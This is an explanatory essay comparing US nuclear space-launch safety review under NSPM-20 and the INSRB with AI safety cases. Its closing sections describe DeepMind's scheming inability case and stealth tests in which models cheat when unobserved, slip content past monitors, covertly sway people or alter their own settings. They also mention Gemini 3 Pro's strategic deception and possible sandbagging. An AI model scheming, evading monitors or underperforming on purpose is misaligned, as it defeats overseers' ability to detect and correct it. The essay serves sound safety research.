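### What risk does NSPM-20 accept?

By 2019 the old process had drawn several complaints. A paper published by UNOOSA (2024), the United Nations' space affairs office, lists some of them: the process treated all nuclear systems alike regardless of risk, took its thresholds from an outdated source, and made it hard for reviewers to talk to designers early, because each panel existed for only one mission. Shockley adds that the government wanted faster and cheaper reviews.

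NSPM-20, the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019), set numerical safety guidelines for the first time. The guidelines are in rem, a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much biological damage different kinds of radiation do. The average American receives roughly 0.6 rem (600 millirem) a year from natural and medical sources, and the usual US limit for radiation workers is 5 rem a year.

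| Dose from an accident to any member of the public | Probability should not exceed |
|---|---|
| More than 25 millirem but less than 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

These are goals rather than legal limits. Planners and launch authorities "should, as appropriate, seek to ensure" that a mission meets them, and NSPM-20 does not forbid a launch that misses one.

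The guidelines are also based only on the dose to the most exposed person. An accident that gave 30 rem to one person would fall in the same row as one that gave 30 rem to each of ten thousand people. For the SNAP reactors, Harty instead estimated the number of people affected. Under NSPM-20, the safety analysis report should separately include a short summary of the chance that anyone receives more than 5 rem and how many people might.

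### Who decides at each level of risk?

NSPM-20 sorts missions into three tiers.

| Tier | What puts a mission there | Who authorizes a government launch | INSRB review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive sources totaling up to 100,000 times the A2 value | Head of the sponsoring agency | No |
| II | Sources above that amount; or at least a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of an accident that gives someone 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor using uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | Head of the sponsoring agency | Yes |
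| III | At least a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of an accident that gives someone more than 25 rem; or a reactor using any other fuel | The President, or the director of OSTP for missions outside defense and intelligence | Yes |

The A2 value, set in the International Atomic Energy Agency's transport rules, is the largest amount of a radioactive material that a shipper may normally put in a package not built to survive a severe accident. For plutonium-238 it is about 0.027 curies, so Tier II begins at about 2,700 curies. SNAP-9A carried 17,000 curies, which would put it in at least Tier II.

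A generator of that size would have needed the President's approval under the 1977 directive and under the 1995 revision, which set the threshold at 1,000 times the A2 value. Today the agency head can approve it, unless the safety analysis finds a high enough chance of a large radiation dose. NSPM-20 therefore moved some launch decisions from the White House to the agency that wants to launch.

The test for which missions remain with the White House is stricter than the safety guidelines. A mission with an estimated 1-in-500,000 chance of giving someone more than 25 rem still belongs in Tier III, even though that risk is one-fifth of what the guideline allows.

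The probabilities come from the sponsor's safety analysis. If the analysts underestimate the chance of a large dose, they can put a mission in too low a tier. A mission that belongs in Tier III could then launch without White House approval, and one with a small source could avoid review by the board. NSPM-20 requires technical peer review of every safety analysis, which should catch some such errors, but the sponsor arranges that review too.

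SNAP-10A would fall in Tier III because its uranium fuel was highly enriched, at about 93 percent uranium-235, far above the 20 percent line. NSPM-20 attributes that line to nuclear nonproliferation, not accident risk, since highly enriched uranium can be used in weapons. Keeping the reactor off until it reached orbit would therefore not change its tier.

The Air Force launched SNAP-10A in partnership with the Atomic Energy Commission. Today, who decided on such a mission would depend on which agency sponsored it. If the Department of Defense did, its secretary would have to ask the President, through the National Security Adviser. A request from NASA or the Department of Energy would go to the director of OSTP, who could approve it or pass it on to the President. In either case, the INSRB would first review the safety analysis.

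If its uranium were enriched to less than 20 percent, the same mission would start in Tier II, and the sponsoring agency could approve its own launch. The mission would move up a tier only if the analysts found at least a one-in-a-million chance of exposing someone to more than 25 rem of radiation. The risk of a core going critical after falling into water would be an important part of that calculation.

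### What changed when the panel became a board?

NASA formed the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board (INSRB) in February 2020. Its members come from NASA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation. Because it is a standing body, it can advise designers before a formal review begins and keep the records of earlier reviews in one place.

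The board works from a charter and a more detailed guide called the playbook. *Overview of the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board Playbook*, by four board members (Helton, Garman and colleagues), describes three stages. While a mission is taking shape, the board follows its progress and offers general feedback. Once the safety analysis is under way, a smaller review group takes over. It reports gaps to the head of the sponsoring agency before the analysis is finished and writes the safety evaluation report, which should come 6 to 12 months before launch. In the last stage, the group stays in place to consider late changes to the mission.

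The board's members are equals, so it has no chair, but each review group has one. Under the charter, the agency sponsoring a mission chairs the group that reviews it. The head of that agency must also agree on the terms of the review, including its cost, with the NASA Administrator, who fills both roles when NASA is the sponsor.

Several rules are meant to limit that influence. Agencies should appoint board members from parts of the organization that have no conflict of interest. Members and outside experts must disclose possible conflicts. Under the playbook, people have a vested interest if they help plan or carry out the mission to advance its goals, though work on its safety program does not count. The sponsor may comment on the board's reports, but reviewers should not misrepresent their findings to placate it.

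The board decides by consensus. If members cannot agree, they write a minority report, which goes to the sponsoring agency and to OSTP, or to the President's office for a Tier III mission. This may be the board's most useful protection, because a reviewer who loses an argument with the sponsor's chair can still bring the problem to the White House, even for a Tier II launch that the White House does not have to approve.

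Like the INSRP, the board only advises. Its safety evaluation report covers how well the sponsor identified hazards, estimated risks and dealt with uncertainty. The playbook's outline for the report also includes how any gaps in that work might affect the launch decision, which is as close as the board comes to giving an opinion on launching. For a Tier II mission, the agency head must consider the report but may approve the launch even if the report finds gaps.

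The board has much less freedom than the INSRP to run its own calculations. Under NSPM-20, the board is "not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis." Shockley finds it unclear whether this bans such work or only limits it, and the board has treated it as a limit. The playbook allows a calculation that addresses a specific issue and takes little effort, with 20 hours as an example limit. Preference goes to calculations that test how sensitive the sponsor's results are to their assumptions.

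In twenty hours, reviewers can check whether a result depends heavily on a doubtful number, but they probably can't build something like the Galileo panel's seafood model. Today's reviewers would have to point out the gap and ask the sponsor to fill it. This avoids duplicated work but makes it harder to find errors that only show up when somebody redoes the calculation. Under the playbook, reviewers should also examine a sample of the analysis and concentrate on the most important risks. The playbook does not cover sabotage, theft or anything that happens before launch.

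NSPM-20 does not contain the word "independence." The board has a wider membership than the INSRP and clearer rules on conflicts of interest, but it depends more on the sponsor for evidence.

### How do commercial launches differ?

The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial nuclear launches in all three tiers. The President's authorization is required only for government missions. To launch a reactor with highly enriched fuel, NASA would need White House approval, but under NSPM-20 a company would need a license from the Secretary. Other laws would still apply, and the NRC may have to license the reactor while it is on the ground.

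For Tier II and III launches, the Secretary must consult other agencies about the safety analysis but chooses which ones. The INSRB reviews a commercial mission only if the Secretary asks. The FAA, which handles launch licenses within the Transportation Department, has published guidance for applicants on the tiers and the board. Shockley reported in 2023 that it remained unclear how the agencies would work together on a commercial review.

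Commercial nuclear launches are the closest counterpart to an AI release, because a private company wants to go ahead and the government has to decide whether to let it. They are also the launches for which NSPM-20 guarantees the least interagency review. However, the official who licenses a commercial launch does not run the organization that built the system, whereas the official who approves a Tier II NASA mission does.

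### Who writes the safety analysis now?

The sponsoring agency is responsible for the safety analysis report, but the Department of Energy and its contractors usually do much of the work. The department also supplies the power source, carries out its own review of the report and has a seat on the INSRB.

Sandia National Laboratories has both reviewed and written safety analyses for nuclear launches. In 2005 it helped the department review Lockheed Martin's final safety analysis report for New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto. In 2019 it wrote the final safety analysis report for Mars 2020. Sandia had much of the relevant expertise both times, but it was checking someone else's argument only on New Horizons.

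### Where do things stand in late 2026?

No mission has yet gone through the board's review and launched. Mars 2020, the last large nuclear mission to fly, largely followed the old review process, though its final authorization followed NSPM-20. In 2023 Shockley expected the board's first review to be of DRACO, a military project to test a nuclear rocket in space. By December 2025 Helton listed only two missions whose sponsors were meeting with the board: Dragonfly, a NASA rotorcraft bound for Saturn's moon Titan, and NASA's Fission Surface Power project, which aims to put a reactor on the Moon.

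The board also has little experience to draw on. No INSRP ever reviewed a reactor for launch, and according to Helton, nobody on the board had worked on a panel before the one for Mars 2020.

The United States could soon launch its first space reactor since SNAP-10A. In March 2026, NASA announced SR-1 Freedom, a spacecraft that will use a reactor to power electric thrusters on a trip to Mars. The American Nuclear Society's *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* gives a target launch date of December 2028. NASA still planned a 2028 launch in its October 2026 update, and on November 24 NASA (2026) announced that the mission had passed a major review and that key elements of the spacecraft were settled. If the launch happens in December 2028, the board's safety evaluation report would come between about December 2027 and June 2028.

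SR-1 will probably fall in Tier II because the government has allotted it high-assay low-enriched uranium, which World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* describes as between 5 and 20 percent uranium-235. The NASA Administrator can authorize the launch unless the safety analysis finds too high a chance of a large radiation dose. NASA would then build the spacecraft, chair the review group, set the terms of the review and decide whether to launch. The outside check would come from other agencies' reviewers, who have the right to file a minority report.

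More reactors may follow. SpaceQ reports that NASA plans to send one called Lunar Reactor-1 to the Moon by 2030. In an April memorandum, the White House (2026) directs the military to pursue a reactor in space by 2031 and asks whether American industry could produce up to four space reactors within five years. The memorandum grew out of a December 2025 executive order, which gave OSTP 60 days to issue guidance on putting reactors in orbit and on the Moon, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative*. In October 2026, NASA and the Department of Energy signed an agreement to work together on all stages of space nuclear development, according to World Nuclear News' *NASA, DOE join forces for 'new era' of space technologies* (2026).

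OSTP coordinates this effort, and its director can also authorize Tier III launches for civilian agencies. These two roles conflict, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's did in the 1960s.

NSPM-20's tiers and dose guidelines appear to remain in force. NASA's list of current guidance still includes NSPM-20, the 2022 charter and the 2023 playbook, which the board labels "for trial use." In 2026, the pressure has been to speed up the process. The April memorandum told agencies to look for efficiencies in safety analysis and launch approval, such as reusing a reactor's safety analysis for several missions, accepting another agency's analysis and sharing environmental assessments. It also gave OSTP 90 days to list obstacles, including launch requirements, and ways to overcome them.

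NSPM-20 already lets a sponsor reuse the analysis of a power source if the new mission stays within the conditions the analysis covered. This could save a lot of work on a series of similar launches, but it could also carry over an old assumption that no longer holds. The playbook warns that in past missions, changing the generator's position on the spacecraft had important effects on the analysis, and a different rocket can expose the same reactor to a very different accident. A board with about 20 hours for a calculation would have to notice such differences mostly by reading.

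## Has independent review made nuclear launches safer?

Independent review probably made some nuclear launches safer, but only one case, the generator Apollo crews took to the Moon, clearly links reviewers to a hardware change that later mattered. In other cases, reviewers reached different numbers from the developer, and the launch went ahead anyway. The accident record can't settle the question, because serious accidents are rare and the United States has launched only 32 nuclear missions.

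### Why did generators stop burning up?

Engineers designed the early radioisotope generators to burn up if they fell back to Earth, spreading their plutonium through the upper atmosphere as fine particles. This would add little to the plutonium that weapons tests had already put there. Even so, Shockley reports that the approach made it harder to get launches approved.

In April 1964 a Navy navigation satellite failed to reach orbit, and its SNAP-9A generator burned up as designed above the Mozambique Channel, off southeast Africa. The Atomic Energy Commission said the accident posed no health hazard, but nobody managed to measure the fallout at the time. In 1972 researchers used measurements from around the world to estimate that 13.4 kilocuries, give or take 2.2, of the generator's 17 had reached the ground. The accident is still the only known release of fuel from an American generator.

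The program then switched to containers that would survive re-entry. Shockley attributes the switch to the accident, not to anything a reviewer found.

NASA's first nuclear payload, a pair of SNAP-19B generators on a weather satellite, used the new containers. In May 1968 the rocket veered off course and controllers aborted the launch. Searchers later found the generators on the ocean floor with their fuel sealed inside, and another mission reused the plutonium. Because the rocket failed early in its flight, the accident did not test whether the containers could survive re-entry.

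Reviewers had more influence on SNAP-27, the generator that powered experiments on the Moon. In 1968 the interagency panel examined the Commission's safety analysis and calculated that the plutonium could disperse if the lunar module came back to Earth unexpectedly. The panel advised the designers to contain the fuel instead of letting the generator disintegrate, and they did.

Two years later, Apollo 13 had to turn back after an explosion on board. The lunar module re-entered with the plutonium and mostly broke up, and the generator sank in the South Pacific near the Tonga Trench. Radiation surveys found no trace of the fuel, so the container probably held, though nobody has recovered it.

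The panel had foreseen this kind of accident and suggested a remedy while the designers could still use it. The designers might have made the change anyway, since the program had been moving toward containment since 1964. But four years after the SNAP-9A accident, the panel still had to advise against relying on disintegration, which suggests that designers had not applied the lesson to every design on their own.

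### Who was right about the shuttle's boosters?

The reviewers' best-documented disagreement with a developer was over how often the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters would fail. Analysts needed that rate to estimate the risk of launching two plutonium-powered probes, Galileo and Ulysses, which NASA planned to send up on shuttles in the spring of 1986. NASA put the rate at 1 in 100,000, while the INSRP estimated 1 in 1,000.

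The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* covers the congressional hearing at which both sides explained their estimates. The panel's number came from three risk analysts who had studied the failure rate in 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, objected that this history did not reflect advances in design or the extra safety margins on rockets that carry people. He said NASA had tried similar calculations for Apollo, but the results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study." NASA's own figure was a design objective based on engineering judgment, so the agency was in effect using a goal as an estimate.

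Panel members had studied booster failure since at least 1983 and had raised the disagreement with NASA several times. The disagreement was still unresolved on January 28, 1986, when the shuttle Challenger broke apart after a booster joint failed, killing its crew of seven. Challenger was supposed to carry Ulysses on its next flight.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, thought that a failure rate of even 1 in 1,000 was probably beyond the technology of the time. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he cited a count by Louis Ullian, a range safety officer who also chaired a panel on launch aborts for the plutonium missions. Of nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman suggested a rate of 1 in 50 for mature designs and perhaps slightly better than 1 in 100 with special care. He also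 quoted NASA's statement, in a 1985 document written for the plutonium safety analysis, that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0," and asked whether NASA meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight. Each flight used two boosters, so NASA had used 50 by then. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, as the panel estimated, the chance of at least one failure in 50 was about 5 percent. At NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 it was about 0.05 percent, and at 1 in 100 it was about 40 percent. One accident can't establish the true rate, but this one was roughly 100 times more likely under the panel's figure than under NASA's.

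The booster estimate mattered because the plutonium containers might not survive every explosion. The Department of Energy said they could withstand 2,200 pounds per square inch. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Cargo Seen Risky for Shuttle Flights*, NASA estimated in its safety analysis that setting off the shuttle's self-destruct charges would produce pressures of 740 to 7,800 pounds per square inch. If the shuttle toppled on the pad, NASA expected no more than 2,050 but allowed for as much as 19,600. A department spokesman thought the Challenger explosion had stayed below the containers' limit.

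Before the Challenger accident, the independent panel's risk estimate was more accurate than NASA's, but it did not protect the crew because the panel reviewed only nuclear missions and Challenger's last flight was not one. Officials from both NASA and the panel told Congress that their dispute was about mathematical judgment, not actual safety. Nobody can know whether the panel would have stopped or delayed the nuclear launches planned for that spring, because the accident kept them from going ahead on schedule.

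The plutonium missions may have influenced how NASA assessed risk more broadly. In a history of risk analysis at the agency, Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) write that Galileo's plutonium was one reason NASA had to do probabilistic studies, and that successful studies of this kind helped show the method's value. After Challenger, NASA brought back numerical risk analysis for the shuttle. This analysis put the chance of a fatal accident at about 1 in 100 launches.

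### What did the later reviews find?

Galileo finally launched in 1989. NASA had canceled its original upper-stage rocket, and the replacement was too weak to send the probe straight to Jupiter. Galileo instead had to pick up speed by flying past Venus once and Earth twice. The Earth flybys created a new way for its plutonium to return to Earth.

Galileo was also the first nuclear payload on a shuttle that the panel had reviewed, according to *The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel's Galileo safety evaluation report*. The reviewers ran a NASA simulation to estimate the source terms themselves. Besides the seafood model, their biomedical group calculated doses from contaminated vegetation and from settled particles that wind might stir up again.

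For Ulysses, launched in 1990, the reviewers identified 19 accidents that could release fuel and judged that 11 of them mattered. *The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel's evaluation of the Ulysses space mission* reports that their risk estimate was higher than the developer's, but that both were relatively small and the review supported a launch. The reviewers did not expect a repeat of the Challenger accident to release any fuel.

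For Cassini, launched in 1997, one review subpanel recalculated the consequences of a failed launch and another recalculated those of an accidental re-entry. Both found lower risks than the developer's safety analysis report had. The panel accepted the developer's results for other unlikely accidents.

The reviewers' risk estimates were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the sponsor's, which is some evidence that they were neither covering for the sponsor nor looking for reasons to object. A lower estimate does not make a launch safer, though it can help officials avoid paying for protection they don't need. None of these differences changed a launch decision. There were no numerical safety guidelines, so nobody could say how much higher the Ulysses estimate would have had to be to stop the mission.

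### What does a record without refusals mean?

Every mission the INSRP reviewed received launch approval. *Perspectives of The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel*, a 1993 paper by officials from the panel's three agencies, says the panel reviewed every nuclear-powered spacecraft the United States had launched. Shockley says the panel was formed in 1968, which would leave 26 launches for it to have reviewed.

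This record of approvals could mean that the review worked as a deterrent. Designers who expect hard questions will fix the weaknesses they know about, and managers may abandon a mission they cannot defend, so the unsafe versions would be gone before a request reached the White House. But the record would look the same if the review were only a formality.

Several nuclear projects ended before any launch review, including the NERVA rocket engine, the SP-100 reactor and Prometheus, which was supposed to power a probe to Jupiter's moons. They are poor evidence that the review deterred missions because, according to Shockley, they lost their funding or never found a practical mission.

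The closest thing to a refusal came before the panel existed. The Atomic Energy Commission at first would not allow plutonium-238 in space generators, but it changed its mind after designers argued that the isotope was better than the alternatives. The first such generator flew in 1961. The Commission was reconsidering its own position, so this is not an example of an independent reviewer stopping a launch.

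The best way to tell whether the review was a deterrent or a rubber stamp would be to trace individual objections through the preliminary, updated and final safety reports. If the review worked, some objections should have led to changes that increased the sponsor's expenses, delayed the mission or reduced its performance. If it was a rubber stamp, objections should tend to disappear without new evidence when the sponsor resisted them. Records of abandoned designs would also help, as would a trial measuring how many deliberate errors reviewers caught in an analysis.

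By this standard, SNAP-27 counts in favor of the review, because a reviewer's objection led to a different design. The booster dispute is harder to classify. The panel held its position for years, but NASA had not accepted the panel's number by the time of the accident.

Outsiders cannot do the same for most missions because the documents are not public. Both the safety analysis and the panel's evaluation are available for Galileo, but not for Ulysses, Cassini, New Horizons or the last two Mars rovers. A 1992 United Nations resolution calls on countries to make safety assessments of nuclear launches public. In the United States, the public mainly gets an environmental impact statement, which NASA publishes before the safety analysis is finished. For Mars 2020, the final analysis gave different results, and NASA had to issue a supplement.

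The Ulysses paper, which came from the three agencies that ran the panel, says the evaluation process has "demonstrated its effectiveness numerous times since the 1960s." It uses "effectiveness" to mean that the President's office could make an informed decision. That is a real benefit, but an informed decision can still be a bad one, and outsiders cannot check how well informed it was without the reports.

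### How much can 32 launches prove?

NASA calls the safety record of its radioisotope systems "outstanding," and so far no accident with an American nuclear payload has done known, serious harm to the public. But a record like this was likely even if the risk was fairly high. If each launch has the same chance *p* of a disaster, the chance of getting through 32 launches without one is (1 − *p*)³².

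| Chance of a disaster per launch | Chance of no disaster in 32 launches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% |

Even if independent review cut the chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, a clean record would be likely with or without it. The record makes a risk as high as 1 in 10 hard to believe, but nobody was proposing to launch at that level of risk.

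A common rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a disaster, one can be about 95 percent confident that the risk per trial is below 3/*n*. For 32 launches, that is about 1 in 11. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 launches without a disaster, or more than 5,000 years at the average pace from 1961 to 2020. The rule also assumes that all the launches were alike, but the rockets, power sources and routes varied a great deal.

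Real accidents provide even less evidence about the containers. They have been in two, in 1968 and 1970, and apparently held both times. Containers that failed in half of all accidents would still have a 1-in-4 chance of holding in both, so confidence in them has to rest mainly on ground tests and calculations, which reviewers can check.

### Is the Soviet Union a useful comparison?

The Soviet Union launched about 38 reactors, most of them on satellites that used radar to track ships. One of these satellites, Cosmos 954, malfunctioned and fell on northern Canada in January 1978, scattering roughly 4 kilograms of fuel and fission products around Great Slave Lake. Radiation was significant only close to the debris, and few people lived nearby. In 1991 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that people could have been hurt or killed if the reactor had come down over a large city.

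After Cosmos 954, President Carter proposed banning reactors from Earth orbit unless they had a fail-safe way to keep radioactive material out of the atmosphere. The Soviet Union refused, but it designed new satellites that could eject the core so that it would burn up completely. Cosmos 1402 did this in 1983, which was estimated to cause far less than one cancer death. In 1988 a safety system on Cosmos 1900 pushed the reactor into a higher orbit.

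The better American record is weak evidence that independent review made launches safer. The Soviet government would not share its safety analyses or explain how it approved launches, so outsiders do not know how much review its reactors received. The missions were also different. Nearly all the American ones used radioisotopes, and the only American reactor went to an orbit that should last for centuries at least. The Soviet radar satellites relied on moving the reactor core to a higher orbit when they finished work. The choice of orbit alone could explain the difference between the two records.

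Too few reactors have also been launched to show whether independent review made launches safer. Two of the roughly 38 Soviet reactors, Cosmos 954 and Cosmos 1402, fell back to Earth and dispersed their fuel. If SNAP-10A had faced the same risk, it would still have had about a 95 percent chance of avoiding that outcome.

A later project provides better evidence that fresh scrutiny helps. In the 1990s the United States imported a model of a Russian reactor, TOPAZ-II, and worked with Russia to develop it further. Early safety work showed that the core could go prompt critical if it fell into the ocean or a flooded trench under the launch pad. SNAP-10A had the same weakness, so American engineers had reason to look for it. The Russian designers may already have known about it.

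### Was the review too lenient or too slow?

Cassini's opponents thought NASA and its reviewers trusted their models too much. Activists tried to delay or cancel the mission because it carried plutonium and would fly past Earth on its way to Saturn. *A Scientific Critique of the Accident Risks from the Cassini Space Mission* argues that nobody had tested the generators in a realistic launch explosion, so estimates of how much plutonium would escape were hypothetical. It adds that NASA conceded in its environmental statement that some would escape.

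The critics had a point, because engineers had exposed the fuel modules to explosions, impacts and fires, but a real launch accident could combine these in ways the tests did not. Independent review could not fully make up for the missing tests, because the reviewers' lower estimates for Cassini also came from models. But the lack of tests doesn't show that the danger was large, since a model can overestimate a release as easily as underestimate it.

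NASA's supplemental statement gave both averages and ranges for the possible health effects. The highest average risk of fatal cancer for an individual was below 1 in 55 million. NASA also considered launching in 2001 on a route that would not pass Earth, so opponents could reasonably ask why it accepted the flyby.

Reformers complained instead that the process was too slow. From Cassini on, the environmental statement, safety analysis and evaluation together took 4 to 8 years, averaging 6.5. The Department of Energy's safety analysis usually took the longest. For Cassini, the final safety analysis came almost eight years after the review panel was formed, and the panel could not finish its own report until then. Speeding up only the review would therefore save less time than the totals suggest, although reviewers' questions may be partly why the analysis takes so long.

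In *Potential Improvements to the Nuclear Safety and Launch Approval Process* (2019), Camp, Klein and colleagues blamed duplicated work and unclear, shifting responsibilities. They warned that designers and mission managers would hesitate to commit money to space reactors while approval remained uncertain. NASA's nuclear power and propulsion team, which had an interest in seeing reactors fly, commissioned the study.

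Approval was uncertain even though every mission had received it. No reactor had been through the process in its modern form, and a designer could not know in advance how much analysis would be enough. A mission can also miss its launch window or lose its funding while it waits for approval.

Camp and colleagues wanted to keep independent technical review but have reviewers spend little effort on accidents in which an unused reactor stays subcritical. They proposed explicit limits for other accidents. For instance, if an accident happened, the chance that the reactor would go critical should be no more than 1 in 1,000. SNAP-10A would probably have failed that test, because water could make its core go critical.

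NSPM-20 adopted dose guidelines later that year. One analyst predicted in 2021 that the new process would save time and money on missions with only small heating units, but very little on those with generators. Fixed limits also make rubber-stamping easier to detect. If the safety reports were public, anyone could see when officials approved a mission that had missed its safety target.

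## What does an AI safety case argue, and how strong is the argument?

Most AI safety arguments so far have rested on what a model cannot do. The developer picks an ability that a catastrophe would require, tests for it, and, if the model fails, concludes that it is safe enough to use. This can be a good argument while models are weak, but it gets worse as they improve. It also depends on tests that are better at finding an ability than at ruling one out. Developers seldom estimate the odds of a disaster, though doing so is the main purpose of a nuclear safety analysis report.

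### What goes into a safety case?

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is a level of risk that the system must stay below. In their example, the chance that the system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people must be less than 1 in 10 million per year. The arguments are claims that together imply that the system meets the objective. The evidence supports those claims and might include test results, expert consultations and a forecast of how far people could improve the model after release. The scope specifies which system the case covers, who may use it and which safeguards are in place.

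The scope should also say when the case expires. The sample case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so gaps in the case count against the developer. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a step in the case. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon because it failed a set of biology questions. One defeater is that an expert might have gotten better answers by asking differently. The developer can run more tests to settle the doubt, or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

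British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, the year SNAP-10A flew. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that engineers in industries like this start a safety case early in development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They object that AI developers mostly write theirs at the end, when the argument amounts to "nobody found a problem in testing." An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of the checks.

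Leaving the SNAP-10A reactor off until it reached orbit did more for safety than any crash test. A comparable step in AI would be to change a model's training so that it never learns much about making weapons. A safety case could cite that change as evidence alongside the test results.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether writing a safety case makes a system safer, though most practitioners think the method works. Critics worry that it produces false confidence.

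### Why might a developer think a model is safe?

An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it, or someone using it, tried. A safeguards argument is that the model may have a dangerous ability, but protections such as filters, monitoring and account bans will prevent harm. Some of these arguments assume that the model itself is untrustworthy and rely on restrictions and monitoring to contain it. A trust argument is that the model would not use a dangerous ability to do harm.

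Developers can move from one argument to another as a model improves. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a model with enough knowledge of some weapons scenarios to trigger an early warning. Google could not tell whether the model had crossed its danger threshold, so it added safeguards and justified them with an internal safety case. The safeguards included blocking dangerous responses, monitoring for misuse and disabling abusive accounts. Later analysis concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

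Developers can also combine arguments. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) claimed that the models were weak at deception on complex tasks and had no consistent dangerous goals. It also described monitoring. Two arguments are better than one if they can fail separately, but these two claims are connected. A model that was good at deception could hide its goals from the people checking them, so if the first claim were false, the second would be weaker too. Anthropic considered this possibility in the report.

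### How did Google DeepMind argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme?

The most detailed public inability argument comes from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues there published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which includes a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers do not want. Phuong and her colleagues argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company, even if its goals were bad.

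Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, lay out the argument's two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

Situational awareness here means working out and using relevant facts about where and how the model is running, and stealth means getting around oversight. If a catastrophe requires both, lacking either one prevents it, so the conclusion follows if both branches are true.

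The safety case supported its first branch by comparing AI models with employees. It considered three ways a model might do harm: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering people toward bad decisions. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. For situational awareness, it relied on earlier writing by AI researchers.

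The second branch relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can close tickets faster by breaking the rules. Another system occasionally checks for violations and penalizes them, so to get the best score the model has to work out when it can cheat without being caught. Other tests involve covering up evidence, getting prohibited content past a monitor and influencing a person's decision. In one situational awareness test, the model has to write something longer than its settings allow, which it can do only by noticing the limit and changing those settings.

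Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at covering its tracks and evading the monitor, and it failed many of the situational awareness tests. But in the stealth test of influence, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35 to 56 percent of the time.

The paper concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. The argument was expected to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, so even on the paper's own terms it expired in 2025.

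The paper also lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Several concern the first branch of the argument. A model works faster than a person, gets more chances to do harm and may write code that reviewers cannot follow. A company might also watch models less closely than employees because oversight is expensive. Other defeaters concern the tests, which may have been too hard or too specific. There were few human results for comparison, and the model may have scored below its true ability, either because of poor prompting or on purpose.

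Publishing these doubts made the case easier to challenge, and outside reviewers later pursued several of them. The doubts about the first branch are more serious because no test score can resolve them. A model without the stealth of the most skilled humans could still do severe harm if ordinary stealth were enough.

### Have newer models kept failing the tests?

The argument still held on these tests after its four months had passed. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed 3 of the 11 situational awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. Google left out the fifth stealth test because earlier models had already passed it. In November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave the same totals for Gemini 3 Pro, which did better than earlier models on some tests and worse on others.

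By then, though, Google needed the inability argument more, because outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency toward strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. That result would have made it hard to argue that the model could be trusted. Google still judged severe harm very unlikely, mostly because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

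Google's tests of hacking ability became outdated faster. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. It used unintended shortcuts on two of them, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved those properly as well. Google could no longer use these tests to show that the model was weak. It had prepared 13 harder challenges that simulated complete attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. Google again concluded that the model was below its danger threshold.

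This was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it shows that to maintain an inability argument, a developer has to keep building harder tests before models master the old ones. The developer also has to explain why failing each new set means that the model is safe.

### What do the companies' safety frameworks require?

Most companies' frameworks rely on inability arguments until a model crosses a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published policies as of December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous without further protection. Regulators have adopted the same idea. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define measurable tiers of risk, and a California law, SB 53, requires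 large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, treats a model that has reached no threshold as acceptable to release. If a model has reached a "critical" level, Google must write a safety case before releasing it. For models that can automate AI research, Google must also write one before high-risk internal deployment. It does not need a safety case to continue developing the model.

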